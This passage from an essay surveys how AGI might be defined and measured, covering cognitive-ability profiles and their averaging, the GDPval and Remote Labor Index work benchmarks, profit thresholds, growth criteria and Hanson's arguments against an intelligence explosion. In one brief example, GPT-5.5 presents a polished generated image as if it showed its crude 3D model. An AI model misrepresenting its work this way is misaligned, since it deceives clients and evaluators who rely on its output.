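|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
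| Mathematics | Solve a problem in algebra or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a few nonsense words into alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, or answer without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
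| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after someone has rotated it | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Say which of two notes is higher | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy out a passage within a minute | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 got full marks for reading, writing and mathematics but none for storing new memories. It could list ideas quickly but got no marks for avoiding hallucinations, which are confident false statements. One sample question concerns Napoleon's strategy in his South African campaign, and the right answer is that he never fought there. On speed, GPT-5 earned marks for reading, writing and arithmetic but none on the other seven tests, which included reaction time and moving a pointer.

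Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed exam. Anyone can test a system on these tasks, using the best tests available at the time, and calculate its score. This makes it harder for a company to raise its score by training a model on the answers, especially if the examiner rewords the questions. However, two examiners can reach different totals. Even the published total has changed, from 58 percent in the first version of the paper to 57 percent in the current one.

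No newer official score seems to exist. The Hendrycks and colleagues web page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 in August 2026, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, from November, still used the paper's scores. But GPT-5 is now an old model. The research group Epoch AI scores it at 150 on an index that combines many tests into one scale, compared with about 162 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, and later models are stronger still. Points on that index can't be converted into points on the ten abilities, but the difference shows that GPT-5's 57 percent shouldn't be taken as a description of AI at the end of 2026.

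The division of points within each ability is more questionable than the total. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as keeping a musical beat and half as much as geometry. These weights may be reasonable for a profile of the human mind, but they would be an odd choice for measuring whether a machine can pursue virtually any objective, since very few objectives require a sense of rhythm and almost all that take more than a few minutes involve planning.

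### Working around a weakness

A system can sometimes make up for a missing ability by using another. A language model that can't store memories can reread all its notes before every reply. One that doesn't reliably remember facts can look them up with a search engine. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they give a misleading impression of generality. Rereading takes a lot of computation, and they say it stops working when a job depends on weeks of accumulated experience.

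Under a goal-based definition, though, a successful workaround is as good as the ability it replaces. Someone with a poor memory who writes everything in a diary still gets to the dentist on time. Whether rereading notes counts as cheating depends on whether AGI means having a human-like mind or achieving goals. The practical objection applies under both definitions, because a workaround that fails after a few weeks will also prevent the system from achieving long-term goals.

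### DeepMind's ten faculties

Google DeepMind researchers published a list of their own in March 2026. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues divide cognition into eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which means producing speech, text, movements or other actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking
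- executive functions, such as planning and resisting impulses

They add problem solving and social cognition, which require several of the basic faculties at once.

This list gives less prominence to school subjects than the Cattell–Horn–Carroll definition does. Mathematics, for instance, doesn't have its own category, whereas planning is a large part of one. Speed is not on the list because it depends partly on hardware and network connections, but Burnell and colleagues would still measure it, since a program that takes six hours to book a flight is much less useful than one that takes a minute.

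Burnell and colleagues propose giving each system unpublished tasks, so that it can't have seen the answers in training, and giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. The resulting profile shows what percentage of these people the system beats at each faculty, though the paper's profiles are hypothetical so far. Burnell and colleagues think existing tests are too weak, particularly for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Google DeepMind therefore started a public competition to design better ones, which Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced in *Measuring progress toward AGI*.

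The comparison group is very different from the one in *Levels of AGI*, which consisted of people skilled at each task. Beating half of all adults with a secondary education at reasoning and memory would not make a machine a competent lawyer, since most of those adults aren't competent lawyers either. Hendrycks and colleagues set a higher standard, the abilities of a highly proficient individual, but they explicitly exclude the combined knowledge of all educated people. A machine could qualify as an AGI on either of the ten-part lists and still be unable to expertly pursue virtually any objective, since no single person can do that. The working definition describes something closer to what a large organisation can do, which is one reason it is so easy to confuse with economic growth.

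If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search. Burnell and colleagues nevertheless recommend testing the whole system with its built-in tools, because companies often don't reveal how the parts fit together and people will use the system with its tools anyway. They recommend giving the human volunteers the same tools. They concede that counting tools as part of a system's ability is rather like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. An ability-based definition that counts tools doesn't completely separate cognition from equipment, since a better search engine can raise a system's score without any change to the underlying model.

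### Combining the scores

A profile doesn't need a total, but a definition of AGI needs some rule for deciding which profiles qualify. Suppose a machine scores 100 percent on eight abilities and 10 percent on the other two. There are at least two ways to average its scores:

Arithmetic mean: (8 × 100 + 2 × 10) ÷ 10 = 82

Geometric mean: (100^8 × 10^2)^(1/10) ≈ 63

The arithmetic mean, which Hendrycks and colleagues use, gives a point the same weight in every ability. If the machine improves from 10 to 20 in a weak ability and falls from 100 to 90 in a strong one, the arithmetic mean stays at 82. The geometric mean rises from 63 to about 67 because it depends on proportional changes, and doubling a weak score raises it more than losing a tenth of a strong score lowers it.

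For "virtually any objective", the geometric mean is the better of the two. Most objectives require several abilities together. Organising a wedding takes planning, memory, arithmetic and tact, and being brilliant at arithmetic doesn't make up for forgetting to invite the groom's parents. To see the effect, treat each score as the chance that the machine succeeds whenever an objective requires that ability, and suppose that it has to succeed at every ability required. If all combinations of abilities are equally common and the chances are independent, the machine's average success rate is:

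| Abilities each objective requires | Average chance of success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 82% |
| 2 | 66% |
| 3 | 51% |
| All 10 | 1% |

The arithmetic mean is right only when every objective needs a single ability. If an objective needs all ten, the machine has a 1 percent chance of achieving it, the same as a machine that scores 63 percent, the geometric mean, on every ability. Real objectives fall between these two cases.

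Both averages belong to one family. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), Fourati uses the general formula

M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n)^(1/p)

where the s's are the scores, n is how many there are, and p sets how far strengths can compensate for weaknesses. When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which would give the example machine 36 percent. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score, which is 10. (Economists use the same formula to describe how easily one input, such as machinery, can replace another, such as labour.) Fourati suggests averaging the results for all values of p from −1 to 1, so that the final figure doesn't depend on any one of them.

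Using the first version of the scores, Fourati finds that GPT-5 scores 58 percent with the arithmetic mean, 16 percent with the geometric mean, and 24 percent on the combined measure. GPT-4 scores 27, 0, and 7 percent on the same three measures. The lower numbers are not very solid because they depend on how Fourati handles zeros. GPT-5 scores zero for long-term memory storage, and any list that contains a zero has a geometric mean of zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth. Using one hundredth instead would raise GPT-5's geometric mean from 16 to 39 percent, even though nobody could tell those two levels of memory apart in practice.

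Fourati also points out that 24 percent is close to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model got about 18 and 10 percent. The similarity is weak support because scores vary widely between tests. A later model, GPT-5.5, scored 85 percent on the same puzzles in 2026, but that doesn't show it was 85 percent of the way to AGI.

The geometric mean also treats too many abilities as essential. A deaf person might score zero on auditory processing and therefore zero overall, although deaf people practise law and run businesses. Having no long-term memory is much more disabling. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a total of 90 percent and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

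The weights matter as much as the type of average. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also borrows from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, but gives half the weight to sensorimotor ability and divides the other half among four kinds of reasoning. A machine with perfect reasoning and no body would score 50 percent, whereas under the Hendrycks definition it would lose no points for lacking a body. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds some merit in taking the list of abilities from a theory that AI researchers did not write and cannot revise to suit themselves. But researchers still choose the weights, how to adapt human tests to machines, and how to combine the results. The universal intelligence measure had a similar weakness, although here the choices are easy to see and dispute.

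### Whether current systems already qualify

Chen, Belkin, Bergen and Danks argued in *Nature* in 2026 that current systems already qualify as AGI. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had said the same of the language models of 2023. They argued that generality is the essential property, and that the models showed it by discussing a huge range of topics, working in several languages, and picking up new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough without performance. They would not yet call a model generally capable at mathematics if it can attempt any problem but often gets the answer wrong.

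By early 2026 the models were much better, and the case against calling them AGI had to be more specific. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Benjamin Todd accepts that AI was superhuman at some cognitive tasks, but lists others at which it was still worse than almost everybody, such as managing projects that last more than a couple of days (getting a contractor to decorate a bathroom, for example) and running a vending machine while somebody tries to swindle the AI. The models also struggled to judge how confident they should be and to learn from experience over more than about a week. Todd concludes that they were impressively general but not AGI on any of the main definitions.

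A common response is that the models are intelligent enough and lack only supporting software, such as a system for keeping notes. Todd doubts that this explains all the gaps, and adds that even if it did, AGI would not exist until someone built that software. Some items on the list may be out of date, because models have improved a great deal during 2026. Todd also suspects that a system could score 100 percent on the ten abilities and still not be an AGI, since some important abilities are hard to test.

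Much of this disagreement is about how to treat a severe weakness in an otherwise capable mind. Someone whose brain injury prevents them from forming new memories may still talk sensibly, do crosswords and give good advice, and it would seem wrong to deny that they have general intelligence. But they would find it very hard to run a restaurant. The case that AGI already exists is fairly strong if the term means the kind of general intelligence this person has, but the memory problem could be enough to rule it out if AGI means the ability to pursue virtually any objective.

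### One general ability or many

Averaging ten scores makes more sense if they all reflect one underlying ability. In people, they partly seem to, since those who do well on vocabulary tests also tend to do well on puzzles and mental arithmetic. Psychologists call this pattern the "positive manifold" and summarise it with a factor called g. Whether scores reflect one ability is also a question for machines, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without using this work.

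AI models show a similar pattern. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Ilić and Gignac (2024) and Ren and colleagues (2024), who found that various capabilities correlate strongly with the amount of computing used to train the model. If more computing raises nearly every score, the scores must tend to rise together. The profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5 in *A Definition of AGI* fit this pattern, since seven of the ten scores rose from one model to the other and none fell. However, memory storage, memory retrieval and speed stayed the same while the total more than doubled, so general progress can leave particular weaknesses unchanged.

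Correlation studies can also miss a weakness that every model shares. If all models score zero on long-term memory storage, the score never varies, so it can't correlate with anything. A statistician could still find a strong general factor in the remaining tests, with no sign that the models can't store long-term memories.

A general factor doesn't show how much an uneven cognitive profile would limit a machine, either. Fourati argues for penalising machines with uneven abilities by citing the positive manifold, the tendency of people who do well on one cognitive test to do well on others. But this tendency shows only that very uneven profiles are uncommon among people. Fourati has better evidence in studies of people whose limited working memory or slow processing holds back their reasoning and learning. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to establish how each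 faculty affects practical tasks.

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to the horsepower of an engine. Horsepower is real and measurable, but it isn't one of the parts, and a single faulty part can reduce it. On this view, having one overall level of intelligence is compatible with having many separate abilities.

It is less obvious whether generality adds anything to a long enough list of abilities. A company could bundle a thousand narrow programs and route each request to the right one. On any fixed set of tests, the bundle could do as well as a single general model. But a system with only a hundred skills might do better on a request that none of the thousand programs could handle, if it could adapt its skills to the new task. Much of what people mean by generality therefore seems to be the ability to learn, which is already on the lists. Burnell and colleagues make learning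 one of their ten faculties. Hendrycks and colleagues give 10 points to storing new memories, but only one to "adaptation", which means working out an unstated rule from being told "right" or "wrong".

Countries show much the same pattern of correlations as AI models. Those with long life expectancy also tend to have good schools, reliable electricity and clean water, and a statistician could extract a general factor of national success from the figures. That factor would largely reflect income per person, because richer countries can afford more of all these things. It would not show that countries have a single ability that produces both clean water and good schools. Computing power may play a similar role among AI models, because it improves most of the abilities that developers use it for.

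## Defining AGI by paid work, profit or growth

Economic definitions of AGI use three criteria that people often confuse: the work a machine can do, the money it earns its owner, and the growth it causes in the whole economy.

An AI system can easily meet one of these definitions without meeting the others. Suppose a company builds a program that can do everything an accountant does. If the law allows only humans to prepare accounts, the company earns nothing from it. If ten companies build such programs and compete on price, their customers save a lot of money but none of the companies makes much profit. And even if one company gets rich, the economy may hardly grow faster, because accountancy is a small part of it.

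### The work a machine can do

OpenAI's 2018 charter uses the term AGI for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Several words in this definition are unclear.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or money. In an economy with 100 workers, for example, 60 might do manual jobs for $30,000 a year and 40 might do office jobs for $90,000. A machine that can do all of the office work but none of the manual work would cover 40 percent of the jobs but two thirds of the wages ($3.6 million out of $5.4 million). It would be an AGI if "most" refers to wages but not if it refers to jobs.

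"Economically valuable" presumably means work that somebody pays for. Looking after a child then counts when a nanny does it but not when a parent does. It is also unclear whether the definition includes physical work.

"Outperform" could mean doing better work, or doing equally good work faster or more cheaply. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional but costs a thousandth as much may take most of the professional's customers. It is also unclear whether the machine has to outperform the average worker or the best one.

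OpenAI has not always used this definition. *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans", which is closer to defining it by ability. A highly intelligent machine without a body would meet that description, but it might fail the charter's test if most valuable work is physical.

Nils Nilsson, an early AI researcher, proposed an "employment test" in 2005. He argued that machines with human-level intelligence would be able to do most of the tasks people do for pay, and that the fraction of jobs they could do acceptably would measure progress towards that point. His lecture slides list occupations that include computer programmers and financial examiners, but also housekeeping cleaners, so a machine that could only use a computer would not get full marks. Nilsson wanted general systems that could learn jobs as people do, rather than a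 special machine for each job.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) lists the employment test alongside others. In the coffee test, a robot has to walk into an unfamiliar house and make coffee. In the robot college student test, it has to enrol at a university, take the same classes as other students and get a degree. MIRI considers the employment test more demanding than either.

Surveys of AI researchers ask about "high-level machine intelligence", but have also defined it differently. In a survey from the early 2010s, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used the phrase for a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. In later surveys, including the one from 2023 with a median date of 2047, Katja Grace and colleagues used it for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to ignore cases where being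 human is an advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to judge whether the machines are feasible, not whether anyone adopts them.

The survey's question about the full automation of labour has the same instruction, so slow adoption isn't a good explanation for why the researchers surveyed put it 69 years later. The main difference is that this question is about whole occupations and the other is about tasks. The researchers may have found it harder to imagine a machine doing an entire job.

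Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher (not the Ng who wrote *On the Definition of Intelligence*), proposed a test in early 2026 that is closer to hiring somebody. A judge gives a machine or a skilled professional a computer with internet access and ordinary software, and designs several days of work for them. They might train as a call centre operator, then take calls and receive feedback. The machine passes if it does the work as well as the professional. Because the judge can choose any work, a company can't train its model for the test in advance. But the test covers only remote work, and a pass would depend a good deal on which jobs the judge chose.

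### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Testing a machine on days of work in many occupations is expensive, so most evidence comes from samples of work. Two of the best-known collections appeared in October 2025, and their results differ greatly.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year. The occupations come from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5 percent of American GDP. Within each sector, the researchers chose those with the largest total wages, provided that at least 60 percent of the work was digital. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. One task is to prepare a price quotation for a customer who wants medical equipment, and another is to write a report on an insurance claim.

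For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the machine's work with a human expert's without being told which was which. The score is the share of comparisons in which they judged the machine's work at least as good. The best model in the first round, Claude Opus 4.1, scored 47.6 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in April 2026.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems on 240 projects, most of which freelancers had already completed for clients. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues bought projects from freelancers on the website Upwork and added other digital work. Each project includes the client's instructions, any files needed for the work, and the finished product. Human evaluators judge whether a "reasonable client" would accept the AI system's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at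 first, an agent called Manus, succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. The projects it completed successfully paid less than average, so Manus would have earned $1,720 of the $143,991 available, or about 1.2 percent.

The newsletter Import AI (2026) reported in July 2026 that the best score had risen to 16.1 percent. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* now gives the best score as 15.8 percent, for Claude Fable 5. The top score on the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* is also 15.8 percent.

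| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the tasks | Experts wrote them | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Average time for a human | 7 hours | 29 hours |
| Typical product | Reports, spreadsheets, slides | Videos, 3D models, designs, audio |
| Best score at launch | 47.6% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |
| Highest official score found | 84.9% (GPT-5.5) | 15.8% (Fable 5) |

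These figures do not include the strongest models of late 2026. OpenAI left GDPval out of the results it published with *GPT-6 Astra* in September and used other tests of professional work instead. On one of them, AutomationBench, the new model scored 41.4 percent, compared with 18.1 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the human in 85 percent of comparisons on one test and 6 percent on the other. Both tests count ties in GPT-5.5's favour, so the difference in scores must come mainly from the tasks or from how GPT-5.5 does them.

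The most important difference is probably the kind of product. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) explains that the Remote Labor Index includes only projects that evaluators can judge by looking or listening, so it has a lot of design, animation and music. GDPval mostly consists of research and writing. Models have generally been better with text than with pictures and sound. In the first round of the Remote Labor Index, they delivered eight-second videos when the client had asked for eight minutes, and drew houses that changed appearance from one view to the next.

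Task length can't explain much of the gap, although Brand and Burnham mention that the freelance projects take people much longer, and models did do worse on longer tasks in GDPval. The Center for AI Safety later found that within the Remote Labor Index, models' success did not fall as the time a human needed rose. Models finished some jobs that take people a long time, such as digital art, in minutes, but couldn't do some short ones, such as writing down the notes of a piece of music.

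The rise from 2.5 to 15.8 percent reflects more time and better tools as well as better models. Brand and Burnham note that the early tests gave models an hour per project and little of the right software. By July 2026 the Center for AI Safety was giving them up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs, and a second AI that criticised the work until it approved the work or the budget ran out. An employer would presumably also provide good tools, so the later figures are a fairer measure of what the models can do.

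The choice of judges can nearly triple a score. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until its results matched human evaluations of earlier models. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9 percent, while human evaluators gave it 6.3 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 made a crude 3D model of a bathroom and used an image generator to produce an attractive picture supposedly showing that model, and the mismatch was only apparent to someone who opened the 3D file.

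Neither collection is a good sample of "most economically valuable work", because both leave out physical work and neither requires talking to clients or colleagues. Their tasks also come with all the necessary information, whereas a large part of many jobs is finding out what the boss wants. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut their instructions to 42 percent of the original length, GPT-5 did worse because it had trouble inferring what was missing. Brand and Burnham conclude that even a perfect score would not show that AI could take over whole professions. They expect that AI would instead change those professions, with people spending more time on planning, delegating and checking.

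Tests that more closely resemble a particular workplace give intermediate results. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models some of their own research organisation's regular work, such as graphic design and project planning. In October the best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* covers professional work in 55 sub-industries. Its leading model has an average score of 77.4 percent but a pass rate of only 45.9 percent. The pass rate may matter more to an employer, since an accountant would still have to correct a tax return that is three quarters right.

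### Checking the work

A machine can be much faster than a person at a task without saving the person much time. In the GDPval sample, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do a task, and GPT-5 needed about 4.5. But experts also took 109 minutes to check the result, and it was good enough only 39 percent of the time. If an expert checks every attempt and redoes the bad ones from scratch, the average time is:

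4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360 minutes

A model that was 90 times as fast as the expert would have made the expert only 1.12 times as fast. GPT-4o, an older model, would have made the expert slower, because so little of its work was usable. If 85 percent of the first model's attempts were good enough and nothing else changed, the expert would be about 2.3 times as fast. Even if the model never failed, the expert would be only 3.6 times as fast if somebody still spent 109 minutes checking each task.

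Patwardhan and colleagues point out that this calculation is somewhat unfair to the models, since people also check each other's work and would get quicker at checking with practice. But it also ignores the cost of disastrous mistakes, and a single wrong diagnosis can cost more than many well-formatted spreadsheets save. Other experts who reviewed GPT-5's failures rated about 3 percent of them as catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong.

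People would check a more reliable machine's work less, so a small improvement in the score could save a lot of time. An employer who trusted the machine completely would save all of the 404 minutes except the 4.5 the machine takes. This is presumably why the charter includes the words "highly autonomous".

### Work that machines make cheap

A deeper problem with the charter's definition is that a successful machine changes which work is valuable. In the economy with 100 workers, office work accounted for two thirds of the wages. Suppose the machine does all of it for a tenth of the price. The same amount of office work now costs $360,000, while the manual work still costs $1.8 million. Office work has fallen from 67 percent of the total to 17 percent, so the machine no longer does most of the economically valuable work. It no longer meets the definition of AGI because it made office work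 cheaper.

The office work would still be worth more than the manual work if people bought more than five times as much of it at the new price. That may happen with software, since people can always think of more programs they want, but it is less likely with tax returns.

Some evidence of this process comes from Upwork. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million contracts between 2021 and early 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, demand fell by about 7 percent for the work most exposed to language models. Hiring became easier to predict from a freelancer's hourly rate and harder to predict from education, experience and ratings combined. Clients seem to have become less willing to pay extra for skill in work that a chatbot could imitate.

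Some other work has become more valuable. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours, and that clients wanted new combinations of skills. OpenAI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the other study is compatible with it. The set of valuable tasks is changing while researchers try to measure how many of them machines can do.

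One solution is to keep using the old prices. GDPval does something like this by valuing each task at the time a professional needs multiplied by the occupation's median wage in 2024. Mazeika and colleagues similarly keep their projects fixed and calculate "autoflation", the percentage by which AI lowers the cost of completing them all. Suppose ten projects cost $100 each and AI can do two of them for $10 each. The total falls from $1,000 to $820, so autoflation is 18 percent.

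Fixed prices work well over a few years but badly over long periods. In 1800 most American workers were farmers. Tractors and combine harvesters now outperform people at most of the work that was valuable then, and some drive themselves, but they are not AGI. Any list of today's jobs could become just as outdated.

Mazeika and colleagues offer a solution to this problem. The electronic calculator replaced people who did sums for a living, but it could not do the other jobs those people then learned. An AI that could do all of today's remote work without special preparation would probably have general skills, so it could also do many of the new jobs that people moved into. The work criterion then depends mostly on the ability to learn, as Chollet's definition does.

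A list of human jobs also leaves out work that people never did. No company ever employed somebody to read billions of web pages in under a second, so a search engine would get little credit for doing it. In an essay for the OECD, the computer scientist Ernest Davis writes that a new technology often transforms the whole process instead of doing what people did. A washing machine, for example, does not scrub clothes on a board. Similarly, if a company reorganised its work around what an AI could do, it might get a lot of use from the AI even if the AI would fail at every existing job there.

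### The $100 billion threshold

The best-known definition of AGI in terms of profit comes from a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and got rights to use its technology, except for AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when AGI had arrived, using the definition in the company's charter. OpenAI's way out of a commercial agreement worth billions therefore depended on the meaning of the charter's phrase "most economically valuable work".

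In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more specific definition of AGI in 2023. Under the agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year at the time of the report.

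A profit threshold made some sense as a contract term because it is easier to apply than a definition based on intelligence. It also suits the clause's purpose, if that purpose was to let OpenAI keep AGI for the public once its investors had made enough money. But the reported criterion was the capability to generate profits, not profits already earned, so the two companies could still have disagreed about how much profit a system would generate.

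OpenAI and Microsoft changed the arrangement in October 2025 so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Several terms still depended on the panel's decision, including how long OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft, but Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 and include models developed after AGI. The announcement did not say what definition the experts should use. In 2026 the companies ended the AGI clause, so their payments no longer depend on a decision about whether AGI exists.

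OpenAI also began to talk about AGI less. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, published a new set of principles, which heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) describes as more concerned with the present than the charter was. However, OpenAI's *Our principles* still mentions working with "other AGI efforts" on safety.

Profit is a poor measure of a machine's abilities because it depends on competition. In GDPval, a human expert cost $361 per task on average, checking a model's work cost $86, and running GPT-5 cost about 76 cents. If only one company had a model that cost the same to run but never failed, customers should be willing to pay up to $275 per task, the cost of the expert minus the cost of checking. At that price, the company would make $100 billion in profit from about 365 million tasks, or slightly more than two a year for every American worker.

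If several companies have equally good models, each can win customers by charging slightly less than the others, until the price falls to a little above 76 cents. Customers then keep almost all of the $274 per task. The models can still do the same work, and people may well use them more, but none of the companies comes close to $100 billion in profit. A company that gave its model away would make no profit from selling it, however intelligent the model was.

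Profit doesn't require generality, either. Alphabet, the owner of Google, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024, mainly from advertising. Software that predicts which advertisements people will click on contributed a lot to this profit, but it can't do much else.

### Growth as the test

Other definitions are based on AI's effect on the whole economy. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined "transformative AI" as AI that causes a transition comparable to or bigger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. Karnofsky used this term partly to avoid arguing about which human abilities a machine must have. A collection of narrow systems could qualify if it changed the world enough. Even a machine with a perfectly human-like mind might not qualify if running it cost more than hiring a person.

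Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, made the idea more precise in a 2020 report on when such AI might arrive. The world economy grows by about 2 to 3 percent a year. Cotra's transformative AI would raise that tenfold, to 20 to 30 percent, if people used it wherever doing so was profitable. The economy would then double about every three or four years.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, suggested a lower figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2025. He dismissed companies' announcements that they had reached AGI as "nonsensical benchmark hacking" and said, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI still contained the AGI clause at the time, so Nadella had a financial reason to distrust such announcements. But his benchmark is also a sensible answer to companies that compare AI to the Industrial Revolution,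 because a technology that important should eventually raise output.

Growth is harder to manipulate than a test score, and statisticians already measure it. In principle, it also counts the gains that competition passes on to customers, which profit does not. But growth depends on adoption, which can be slow. Suppose an AI raises output by half in any firm that uses it. It adds about 2 percentage points to growth if firms producing 4 percent of output adopt it each year, and about 10 if firms producing 20 percent do. The same AI therefore passes or fails Nadella's test depending on how quickly managers buy it, workers learn to use it and governments permit it.

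In the faster case, every firm has the AI after five years. Unless it keeps improving or helps people invent other things, growth then returns to its old rate, although output stays 50% higher than it would have been. A definition based on growth would imply that AGI existed for five years and then disappeared, which would be strange. Growth is a rate of change, so a machine could still be able to do a great deal of work after it stopped causing growth.

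Cotra's condition that people use the AI wherever it is profitable avoids the problem of slow adoption, but it means that GDP figures don't directly show whether an AI meets the definition. Someone has to estimate how fast the economy would grow if every profitable use had already spread, which requires knowing which jobs the AI can do, how much checking it needs, and how much people would buy at the new prices.

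## Is general ability the same thing as economic growth?

Definitions based on growth treat it as a sign that AGI has arrived. The identity claim goes further and treats AGI and growth as the same thing. The argument for it has three premises:

1. General intelligence is the capacity to achieve virtually any goal.
2. Economic growth is improvement in that capacity.
3. The capacity has always improved through many separate innovations.

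If all three are true, progress toward AGI is the same thing as economic growth, and it will be as gradual and spread out as growth has been.

Nobody seems to have defended the whole argument in this form. Robin Hanson and the philosopher Magnus Vinding made most of its points while arguing against a more specific idea, the "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, traces this idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. The idea is that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design a better machine. That machine could do the same, and people would soon fall far behind.

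### Hanson's theory of betterness

In *The Betterness Explosion*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson imagines that somebody discovers a general theory of how to make things better. The discoverer uses it to become healthier, richer and better organised, and to improve the theory itself, which makes everything else easier to improve. Soon this person can build a better business, win elections or design a better weapon, and might take over the world. It would then be very important for the first discoverer to be nice.

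Hanson expects readers to find this silly, and he thinks the intelligence explosion is nearly the same story. "Better" describes what people want, and there is little reason to think that all the things people want have a common ingredient. Similarly, when we call a person, a company or a country intelligent, we mostly mean that it has many useful mental capabilities. To make it more intelligent, we would have to improve a lot of them, and a theory that helps with one seldom helps with the rest. The one exception Hanson allows is removing an artificial limit. If a drug has left somebody hardly able to think, taking it away improves most of their mental abilities at once.

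Hanson admits in passing that "intelligence" means only mental betterness, but adds that most of the betterness we care about is mental. The claim that general ability is the same thing as economic growth depends heavily on the second point. Improving cognition comes close to improving everything if Hanson is right, but not if many goals depend mostly on steel, energy or permission.

Hanson makes a similar argument about cities in *Is The City-ularity Near?*. He cites an estimate that the land around New York City, not counting the buildings, was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002. It is valuable mainly because the city is organised so that people there can deal with many others. Land elsewhere is plentiful and much cheaper, so anyone who could design an equally good city from scratch could make trillions. With a deep mathematical theory of cities, they could spend the profits on better theories,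 better cities and eventually a war machine. Nobody worries about this because cities work well mostly by "getting lots of details right". Hanson thinks minds are similar, with parts that depend on each other in so many ways that nobody knows enough to redesign the whole at once.

One weakness of the comparison is that nobody can copy New York. A developer who learns how to improve one neighbourhood still has to rebuild the next, whereas anyone with an improved program can copy it for almost nothing. So although a mind may need as many details as a city, somebody has to get them right only once.

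### UberTool

Hanson had already made the case using tools in a 2008 online debate, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Some tools help people make other tools, as a lathe can cut the screws for a better lathe. Hanson imagines a firm called UberTool that picks a set of tools that all help to improve one another, spends millions improving them, and keeps the main results secret. It plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asks what evidence would persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance of success. Tools sometimes improve one another in bursts, but the bursts usually end quickly. By Hanson's count, no more than three in human history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

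Douglas Engelbart's team was the nearest thing to a real UberTool. Engelbart, who invented the computer mouse, saw in 1962 that computer tools could help people make better computer tools. In 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up without taking over anything. Hanson doubts that a trip to the future to see modern software would have helped the team much, because useful tools need more than a few key insights. They also need "thousands of small insights" from a large community of people who build and use them.

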